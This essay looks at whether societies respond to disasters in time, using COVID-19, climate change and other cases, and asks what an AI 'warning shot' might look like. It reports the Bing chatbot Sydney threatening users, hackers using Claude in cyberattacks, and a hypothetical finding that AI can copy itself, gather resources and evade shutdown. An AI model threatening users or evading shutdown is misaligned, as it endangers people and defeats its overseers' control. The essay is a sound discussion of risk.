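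Alarm mattered even less with metals. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. Builders then switch to plastic pipes, telephone companies lay glass fibre, and mining firms open deposits that were not worth digging before, even if none of them worries about the world running out of copper. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals of their choice would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid him $576. Simon was also lucky, because Ehrlich would have won the same bet over many other decades of the century.

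Forecasters who extend a trend in consumption and ignore how prices affect it make the kind of error Schubert describes. But their failures are weak evidence about whether fear of AI will produce a response. A shortage raises the price of the scarce good, which discourages people from using it. Nothing similar happens as AI becomes more dangerous, because its price does not include the risk its users impose on others, and more capable systems usually attract more users.

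### 1914, 2008 and climate change

One commenter on Schubert's post gave the First World War as an example of "anti-sleepwalk bias". The crisis lasted a month, from the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia on 28 July, and people assumed that the diplomats would settle it. The example would count against Schubert's claim only if forecasters had wrongly expected people to act to prevent the war, and he replied that it was unclear whether the commenter meant this or only that people had sleepwalked.

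There is some evidence of the second for 1914. Diplomats had contained the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, and the historian Niall Ferguson found that the prices of the great powers' government bonds hardly moved until late July. Investors evidently expected another settlement. But in 1887 Friedrich Engels had predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would slaughter one another. Schubert's list of forecasts that were too gloomy opens with Engels's collaborator, Karl Marx. Choosing Engels instead would have given Schubert an example of a gloomy forecast that came true.

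The main error before the financial crisis of 2008 was misjudging the danger rather than the response to it. Few forecasters saw that losses on American home loans could bring down large banks, so most had no reason to predict how governments would respond. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, told Congress that the damage seemed likely to be contained. The eventual response was fast and very large. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Many investors did misjudge the response to Lehman's troubles. They expected the government to arrange a rescue, as it had for a smaller bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008.

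Climate change is the hardest of the three to judge because it is still unfolding. Commenters on Schubert's post disagreed about whether it counts as a disaster that happened despite warnings. The response has been weak. In 1992 rich countries set a goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Visible harm has not reliably strengthened the response. AI Impacts found mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about the climate, and even less clear evidence that it affects policy.

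Forecasts of how societies will respond to warnings have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1992, governments expected to do more about climate change than they did. But in 2015, the United Nations Environment Programme projected that emissions would rise 16% by 2030 under the policies then in force. By 2023 the projected rise was 3%, partly because solar power and batteries had become much cheaper. Anyone who took the 2015 projection as a prediction would have been too pessimistic. *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, writing as John Q, 2009) compares the responses to climate change and Y2K. Governments and companies spent billions on Y2K without any serious scientific study of it, though the science on climate change is far stronger. This suggests that the strength of the evidence has little effect on the size of the response.

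### Scoring the six cases

The table applies Schubert's five conditions for real sleepwalking to each danger. "Yes" means that the condition was present and made sleepwalking more likely.

| Danger | Too fast? | Unclear or hard to observe? | Low salience? | Conflict or free-riding? | Harder than expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ozone layer | No | Until 1985 | Until 1985 | Partly | No |
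| Food and metals | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| War in 1914 | At the end | Partly | Until late July | Yes | Partly |
| Crisis of 2008 | At the end | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Climate change | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Yes | Disputed |

Schubert assigned only the entries for 1914, 2008 and climate change. The others are judgements made with knowledge of which dangers people escaped, so the neat split between the top three rows and the next three may partly reflect hindsight. Still, in the three cases where people dealt with the danger, it may have helped that the remedy turned out to be cheaper or easier than they had feared, and that few of those who had to act stood to lose much by acting.

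By these criteria, AI most resembles climate change. In both cases, free-riding is a serious obstacle, and the people who would have to show restraint make money by carrying on. Y2K was nearly the opposite, because every owner gained from repairing their own computers whatever their rivals did, the deadline was fixed, and programmers knew what a repair involved. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the hope that preventing dangerous AI will go more like Y2K than like COVID-19, but AI has no agreed deadline and no known repair. The effort to protect the ozone layer gives more reason for hope. A small number of companies made most CFCs, as a small number now build frontier models, which makes a treaty easier to enforce. But DuPont had other products to sell in place of CFCs, and nobody has yet offered AI companies a safe product that would earn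 them as much.

People who expect AI to improve very suddenly would reject the comparison with climate change and instead choose the outbreak of war in 1914 or the financial crisis of 2008, when pressure built up over years before the crisis broke out within weeks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) groups AI with both climate change and COVID-19, as dangers whose consequences could be irreparable by the time we see them.

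Others doubt that any of the six cases is a guide to AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the arguments of prominent figures in the AI debate, traces part of the disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to this question. LeCun expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step as AI advances, and well-behaved AI systems to counter rogue ones, so that mistakes remain recoverable. Yampolskiy replies that a history of recoverable mistakes has no bearing on a danger that allows no second chance. His objection applies to the failures in the table as much as to the successes, since even the First World War left survivors who could try to prevent another war.

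## COVID-19 as a test with recorded forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic comes closer to a fair test than any of those six cases because some people published dated forecasts of how others would respond before they did so. Sammy Martin, a writer on LessWrong, collected several of these forecasts in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks) in 2020. He argued that he and many others had expected the virus to spread almost unchecked because they underestimated how forcefully people would act against it.

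Martin's collection is still not a random sample. He chose forecasts that illustrated an error he had already noticed, and several came from a community that thinks a lot about catastrophes. He also wrote in mid-2020, before most of the pandemic's deaths, so some of his verdicts need revising.

### Three gloomy forecasts

On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and LessWrong commenter, predicted that the virus would kill 190 to 760 million people. Epidemiologists expected about half the world to catch it, and early reports suggested that 10% to 20% of those infected would need hospital treatment. He thought hospitals would be overwhelmed and most of these patients would die, killing 5% to 10% of the world's population. He later halved the lower figure because the data on severity were doubtful. When another commenter asked whether the forecast depended on the virus spreading widely,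 he called it "more or less unconditional", since he could not see what would stop the virus.

Others in the same discussion did allow for a response. One gave only about a 14% chance of a death toll as high as 2.5%, partly because people would try harder to avoid a deadlier virus. Another expected governments to spend as if they had declared war.

Researchers measure the pandemic's death toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths above what past trends would predict. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, a study covering 204 countries and territories, estimates 5.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10 million in 2021. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature death, estimates that deaths from January 2020 to early May 2023 were 13% above normal. Since about 58 million people die in an ordinary year, that means roughly 25 million excess deaths,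 less than a seventh of Wei Dai's lowest figure.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that most governments could suppress the virus. On 19 March he warned them not to have high hopes if they copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy, which included forcibly isolating the sick. Within two months, New Zealand, Germany and several other countries had suppressed their first waves with only some of China's measures.

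Most of them could not sustain it. *Beyond death counts*, a study of 28 European countries, found about 452,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 563,000 in 2021. Worldwide, only seven countries and territories had fewer deaths than normal over those two years combined, and all but Mongolia were islands. Hanson was too pessimistic about spring 2020 but largely right about the next two years.

The estimates in *Global health 2050* show how much the timing varied:

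| Deaths above normal | 2020 | 2021 | January 2022 to early May 2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −1.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| China | −1.1% | 3.7% | 11% | 5.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 2.4% | 14% | 6.4% |
| Germany | 4.8% | 8.0% | 11% | 8.1% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 18% | 8.4% | 14% |
| India | 12% | 40% | 15% | 21% |
| Russia | 21% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
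| World | 8.8% | 21% | 11% | 13% |

As his third example, Martin reports that behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work. Compliance was higher than they expected. This is the clearest case of sleepwalk bias in the collection, because the advisers were forecasting the public's behaviour directly.

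The forecast may also have done harm. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) blames the government's slow start on fears of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions. If that is right, officials delayed measures because they wrongly expected the public not to obey them.

### Was the virus simply milder than people feared?

Wei Dai could have been wrong about the virus rather than about people. A later comment on Martin's post estimates that 2.3% of the British people who had caught the virus by July 2020 went to hospital, far below the 10% to 20% that Wei Dai had assumed. With this figure, and his other assumptions unchanged, his calculation becomes

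50% infected × 2.3% needing hospital = 1.15% of the world's population

That is just under 90 million deaths, so the milder virus accounts for most of his error. The remaining gap, from 90 million to about 25 million, reflects hospitals that mostly kept working, infections spread over three years, and vaccines. This split is rough because Britain's population is older than the world's and some sick people stayed away from hospital.

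Martin replied that forecasts of how many people would catch the virus also looked too high, and that severity could not explain this. That was a good argument in mid-2020, when fewer than one in ten people in Britain had caught it. But the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, later estimated that about 44% of the world's population had caught it by November 2021, compared with the 50% Wei Dai had assumed. Precautions saved many lives by delaying infections until people had vaccines and doctors had better treatments, but they did not prevent most of the infections.

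Wei Dai became more hopeful in 2020 after reading a blog post which argued that every modern population would take drastic measures rather than let its hospitals collapse. The post also predicted that the virus would probably never reach high numbers again in China. That prediction held for nearly three years, until China dropped its controls in December 2022 and most of its people caught the virus within about two months.

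### Forecasts that were too hopeful

In late February 2020, according to Martin, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people, which it later did. They and the "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, also consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. The official count stayed below that, at about 7 million, but excess deaths had passed 15 million by the end of 2021.

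In the United States, some of the most influential forecasts were far too low. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) describes how IHME projected on 15 April that the virus would kill a total of 60,308 Americans. By mid-September it had killed more than 200,000. Shefrin blames optimism bias and groupthink, among other causes, but forecasters also misjudged how the public would respond. A White House forecast in March of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths assumed that Americans would maintain and even improve their precautions. When states began to reopen, IHME raised its projection to 134,475.

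British advisers had underestimated how strictly people would initially follow the rules, while American forecasters overestimated how long people would stay careful. A forecaster who expects a strong reaction and assumes it will last has corrected only the first error and may be too optimistic.

### The late strong reaction as a control system

Martin called the reaction he had failed to predict the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a phrase in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero* that means "we who are about to die don't want to". He claims that governments and individuals react to an imminent danger more strongly than many people expect, but plan badly beforehand and ease off once the danger recedes. He and Schubert agreed in the comments that they had independently noticed the same thing. Sleepwalk bias is the forecaster's mistake of not foreseeing this late, strong reaction.

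Martin used the idea to explain a puzzle about the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people to whom each infected person passes the virus. Cases grow if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Without immunity or precautions, *R* for the original virus was roughly 3. Yet in the United States, where the national response was poorly coordinated, it hovered near 1 for months. Drawing on a suggestion from the blog Slate Star Codex, Martin proposed that people were behaving like a thermostat:

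1. Cases rise, and people hear about full hospitals and sick neighbours.
2. They stay at home more, and officials close schools and bars, so *R* falls below 1.
3. Some weeks later, cases fall.
4. People feel safer and go out again, and officials lift the rules. *R* rises above 1, and the cycle starts again.

Manrubia and Zanette (2022), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, tested whether individual caution could produce this pattern without government action. Each person in their simulation has some probability, *p*, of risking infection at each step. If a fraction *q* of the population is infected, everyone's *p* falls by *ωq*, where *ω* measures how strongly people react. If someone takes the risk and stays healthy, their *p* rises by a random amount up to *ρ*, but never above its starting level.

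With *ω* and *ρ* set to zero, the virus spread through the population in one large wave. With *ω* at 0.05 and *ρ* at 0.25 there were three waves, and raising *ρ* to 1 produced nine. The waves shrank over time, and the average *R* approached 1. Caution also left more people uninfected at the end. The simulation shows that the thermostat could work, but not that it caused what happened in any particular country.

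Real behaviour fits the idea only partly. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) modelled people who become more careful as deaths rise, and found that deaths can plateau for a long time while most people remain susceptible. In the preprint, they also compared the model with data on Americans' movements. People in nearly every state they studied had started moving around more before deaths peaked, but a simple thermostat response would have kept them cautious until deaths fell. More detailed models that included fatigue fitted better, which suggests that people came to tolerate a level of danger that had earlier kept them at home.

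An *R* near 1 is also weaker evidence for the thermostat than it looks. If each round of infection takes five days, an *R* of 1.5 multiplies cases about 1,500 times in three months, while an *R* of 0.7 divides them by about 600. Any epidemic that lasts many months without exploding or dying out must therefore have an average *R* close to 1, whatever the reason. In most places in 2020, too few people were immune for immunity to be the main reason, so the most likely explanation is that people changed their behaviour, voluntarily or because they had to.

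*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. This result would be expected if case numbers changed little, but the models could also have been bad.

Even if a society's reactions hold *R* at 1, deaths may stay terribly high, since *R* can equal 1 in a country with 20 deaths a day or with 2,000. Martin thought that planning could do better than this, and he pointed out that European lockdowns had brought *R* down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's to 0.4.

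### What lateness cost

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, but they did not plan for a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), none of them had an exit strategy when they imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

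The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the first wave's toll. It also concludes that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. A critic in UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The 23,000 figure depends on assumptions about what people would have done without an order, and many had begun staying at home before 23 March. There is less doubt that the margin was narrow. The Inquiry's 2026 report on healthcare found that the health systems "came close to collapse".

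The four governments then repeated many of the same mistakes, although scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. A more contagious variant spread in late 2020 while ministers pressed on with plans to relax the rules for Christmas, and another lockdown followed in January. Scotland had done better that autumn, when it quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown. For most of 2020, though, British governments largely reacted to current conditions and took little account of forecasts.

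### Preparedness since the pandemic

Some people hoped in 2020 that the world would take pandemics much more seriously. Governments have since agreed to do a good deal but have funded much less of it. In May 2025, World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted what WHO describes as the world's first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding instrument. But they have not finished its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

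In October 2026 the UN General Assembly passed a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the declaration puts the annual funding shortfall at $15 billion, and that an alliance of campaign groups found few measurable commitments in it. Governments described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" in a July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026).

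The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded 20 projects $499.6 million in new funding in February 2026 (Fletcher, 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*), about 3% of one year's shortfall.

Meanwhile, older funding is shrinking. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) describes the 2025 cuts to international health funding as unprecedented in scale and speed. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft 2027 budget would cut global health and crisis preparedness while raising defence spending, though some German policymakers are resisting. The United States had similarly scaled back its preparedness before COVID-19, when the White House disbanded its pandemic office in 2018.

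This looks like the relaxing half of the thermostat, but fading fear of pandemics may not be the main cause. The cuts of 2025 also hit programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and governments have been moving money to defence. Health officials and drug company executives have noticed this shift. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that they asked governments in October to treat preparedness as national security.

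### What carries over to AI

Martin imagined AI developing over a couple of years much as the pandemic did. In his scenario, warning signs grow a little every day, but most people ignore the researchers who raise the alarm and learn little from small disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly, and governments ban or restrict AI development either just before the crisis or just too late. He concluded that even a short warning could make a large difference, although, judging by past behaviour, people would probably waste it.

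The pandemic gives some support to this scenario, but the thermostat worked under conditions that may not hold for AI. People could follow case counts and hospital admissions daily and see the harm grow step by step. No comparable daily figure exists for how close AI systems are to escaping control. If the danger stays hidden until it is very large, people will have nothing to react to before then. Martin also suspected that people fear disease partly from instinct and historical memory, and that an unprecedented danger from AI might frighten them less.

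Self-interest also helped. One commenter on his post pointed out that people who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others. Free-riding was therefore a much smaller obstacle than it is to restraint in AI development.

How fast a threat grows also affects whether a late reaction can stop it. Martin noted that the same late reaction would have stopped a virus with an initial *R* of 1.5 to 2 but would have been hopeless against one with an *R* of 8. Nobody knows which virus AI will more closely resemble.

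A lockdown can also shrink an epidemic, because infected people pass the virus to fewer others before they recover. A pause in AI development does not make existing systems less capable, and copies of a model that have already spread are hard to recall. Restrictions on AI may prevent further danger without removing the danger that has built up, so acting late is more harmful than it is in an epidemic. The thermostat also works by trial and error, which is impossible when a disaster allows no second chance.

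Another commenter doubted that a late ban on AI would hold. By the time people panicked, he argued, developers might need only 10 to 100 times more computing power to reach superintelligence, and better algorithms could close that gap within several years despite the ban. A delay of several years could still be valuable if people used it well. Delaying infections in 2020 saved so many lives because vaccines arrived within a year, which was possible because scientists had been working on related viruses and vaccine technology long before the pandemic.

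## Whether AI's dangers will become visible in time

Without an equivalent of the pandemic's daily case counts, people may not see the danger from AI in time to prevent it. They may watch AI systems become more capable for years without agreeing that the systems have become more dangerous.

### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI arrived would make everyone agree that it was near. He was replying to people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was closer.

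His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. When two of the three were actors pretending not to care, the real student responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wanted to look frightened, so each student tried to appear calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only calm faces.

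A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Yudkowsky thinks people need this common knowledge more than they need further evidence.

He expects AI to produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people can always explain an achievement away. Some people had thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had supposed. People can explain every later success the same way.

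Experts are little help, because they tend to judge how far away an invention is by how hard the work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, since companies pay experts to work on problems that aren't already easy. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

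Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay attributed part of the gap to question order, since the first group had just given dates for a series of easier jobs. If so, few of the researchers had a settled estimate that an event could change.

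Outsiders are even worse placed to see a breakthrough coming, because its timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, while they judge by what they know themselves. When Fermi's reactor was already running in Chicago, most physicists probably still thought nuclear power was decades away.

Even a clear sign of danger might not help, under what Yudkowsky calls the "law of continued failure". He argues that a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of them, because a competent country would already have replaced the passwords. The ozone treaty fits this law fairly well, since diplomats were already preparing for a treaty before scientists reported the ozone hole. COVID-19 fits less well, because British ministers imposed a lockdown despite having no plan for one, though they did so late and with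 heavy losses.

### What public progress does and does not answer

In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that could reprogram itself and rapidly become far more intelligent. In the 2017 essay, he still thought there was a significant chance that outsiders would see little before the end.

So far, companies have sold one generation of AI models after another to the public, and anyone who uses them can see them improve. Critics of the fire-alarm argument reply that this gives people years to learn the risks of each model and researchers time to demonstrate how it can fail.

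This is a good answer to the claim that the public will see nothing, but people may still disagree about what they see. Yudkowsky imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

His prediction that people would never be able to discuss the danger without fear of looking foolish now looks wrong. In 2023, without any single event forcing them to, many leading AI scientists signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. Signing together did much of what an alarm would do, because it showed the signatories and everyone else that respectable people held this fear.

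The fire alarm comparison also leaves out that people install alarms and schools drill children to respond to them. A government could similarly announce in advance that a particular test result would trigger particular restrictions. The restrictions could then take effect while people still disagreed about what the result meant, just as people leave a building before they agree on whether there is a fire. The difficulty is agreeing on the trigger, and Yudkowsky expects every proposal to name a different one.

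Societies also do not always need to agree about AGI to respond adequately. Legislators can restrict a model that helps people make biological weapons even if they disagree completely about when machines will match human intelligence. The fire-alarm argument is stronger for loss of control, where the worst danger comes from systems that do not exist yet.

### Sydney and the meaning of a near miss

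In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It had no means of killing anyone, and many people found it funny. They made memes about it and set its outbursts to music.

The essayist Gwern Branwen used this episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a system that tried to manipulate people and failed, while another sees a bug that engineers can quickly patch. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible, roughly took the second view. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot may mean only that they will do so once they are convinced.

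Branwen thinks early incidents will usually look harmless because weak systems make clumsy attempts. Adults similarly laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill someone, because the child is too weak to do it and they know that nearly all children grow up into decent people. But nobody has the same assurance about AI systems. A near miss can also reassure people. Someone who hears how often the Cold War nearly turned nuclear may conclude that the danger was serious, or that it was exaggerated because no nuclear war followed.

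The objection is strongest when incidents do no harm. People would find it hard to joke about an AI system that had killed 500 people, although they could still disagree about whether it was a sign of anything worse. The objection is also weaker if people write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds, because they can't then dismiss that evidence so easily when it appears.

### What sceptics and worriers said would change their minds

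*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people to make this kind of commitment. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good.

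The participants read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' had fallen only from 25% to 20%.

They also estimated what the risk would be if certain events happened by 2030. The table gives the median estimates for six of these events. "Alignment" is the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

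| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (sceptics / worriers) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if it happens / if not) | Worriers' risk estimate (if it happens / if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one within three years | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 17% / 23% |
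| AI sways a democratic election without anyone telling it to | 0.3% / 2% | 1% / 0.1% | 20% / 21% |
| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 10% / 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 24% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |

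Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would raise the sceptics' estimates about tenfold, but only to around 1%. The sceptics could not consistently have expected a much larger rise. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, because otherwise her estimate should already be higher.

People who think a catastrophe is unlikely may still support precautions. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A warning shot might therefore lead to action even if it did little to narrow the two sides' disagreement about the probability.

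The mathematics question concerned a list of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, such as the Collatz conjecture. Neither group of participants thought AI was likely to solve one by 2030, and neither expected a solution to make them much more worried. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people can see a spectacular advance without taking it as a sign of danger.

The worriers' answers about the two disasters are harder to interpret. One disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage, and the other had to kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage. The worriers' median estimate of the risk after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question. It was 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. With more time, some of them may have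 given more weight to how people would react. One sceptic said that a limited warning shot could lower the risk if it caused enough alarm.

The question most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worrier. For a typical pair, though, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, mostly because the worriers' concern would ease if evaluators didn't find these abilities. If evaluators did find them, the gap between that pair's estimates would widen from 23 percentage points to about 30.

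Each group said it would learn most from people like itself. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worriers it was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mainly trusted their peers to have good reasons for changing their minds. But the pattern also resembles the smoke-filled room, where each student watches the others before deciding whether to move.

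The two sides also differed over how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Six worriers lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. These three had evidently expected less of a reaction, as sleepwalk bias would predict.

The figures come from only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they do not indicate what legislators or voters would do. People may also misjudge how they would react to a disaster they have only imagined. Past accuracy does not show which side to trust either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts in a larger group, recruited in 2022, and found them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions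 settled by mid-2025.

### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

The 2026 post that called habituation "frog boiling" offers a more systematic way to judge possible warning shots. It lists eight criteria that an event should meet to produce an effective response. The table summarizes the post's reasoning about two events that people often suggest as warning shots.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
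|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes, unless defenders stay ahead |
| Timely: it leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden: people feel the effects within a short time | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected: it goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful |
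| Attributed: people believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Policy ready: a workable response already has advocates | Not judged | Not judged |

A pandemic would frighten people, but they might never connect it with AI. Scientists still do not know for certain where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began. Finding out whether a chatbot helped somebody design a virus would be harder still. The company that runs the chatbot might have deleted the conversations or prefer to hide them. The culprit could also have spread the work over several accounts, or run a model on a private computer, leaving no record with any company.

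Even if investigators proved that AI had helped cause a pandemic, governments might respond by investing in vaccines and in screening of synthetic DNA orders. AI would probably help with both of these sensible precautions, so the disaster could speed its adoption. The pandemic might also overwhelm governments while slowing AI developers much less. People would then have less chance of preventing the next disaster than they had of preventing the first.

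The attention an attack on infrastructure gets depends on how much it disrupts ordinary life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

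Investigators would probably notice AI's part in a major cyberattack. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code revealed that they were using AI agents. But people have expected worse cyberattacks for years, and if the attacks grow gradually, no single one may stand out. Developers can also argue that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, as Anthropic did after finding in 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an operation. If a hostile country were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that country.

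The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that prompts an appropriate response, so governments should not wait for one. It supports an immediate halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, and it judges events by whether they would help bring that halt about. Someone who thought strict safety testing would be enough could judge the same events more favourably.

### Whether all eight are necessary

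If each criterion had an 80% chance of being met once the others had been, an event would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. Past cases suggest that few of the criteria are essential, which makes this figure less discouraging.

"Likely" affects how often warning shots happen, not whether they work. An improbable event can be very persuasive once it has happened.

Surprise helps mainly when people need to change their beliefs. A focusing event can change their priorities instead, even if they had feared it for years, as with the accident at the missing pedestrian crossing.

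Dangers can also prompt action without being sudden or visceral. The ozone hole formed high above Antarctica, where nobody could see or feel it, and scientists found it by comparing years of measurements. Owners of computer systems fixed the Y2K problem before most of the failures could occur. Even according to the post, society might wake up without a sudden event, though this would be much harder.

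Halting AI development would require a backlash, but some useful policies would not. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created a national aviation agency. Americans kept flying, and better air traffic control made flying safer without any hostility towards aircraft. Similar measures for AI might not be enough if experts cannot find a way to make very capable systems safe.

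Having a policy ready makes a good response more likely, but governments can improvise, as Britain's did with their first Covid lockdown. Improvising took time, and a similar delay would be more dangerous if there were only a few weeks to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The other two criteria are harder to do without. People need to connect an event with AI before it can lead them to control AI, although they could make the connection wrongly. To be useful as a warning, the event must also come while people can still prevent a catastrophe. However, the connection with AI need not come from the most frightening event. For example, a blackout might get the public's attention in June, and a laboratory test might show in September that AI could cause a much worse one.

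### Acting on argument alone

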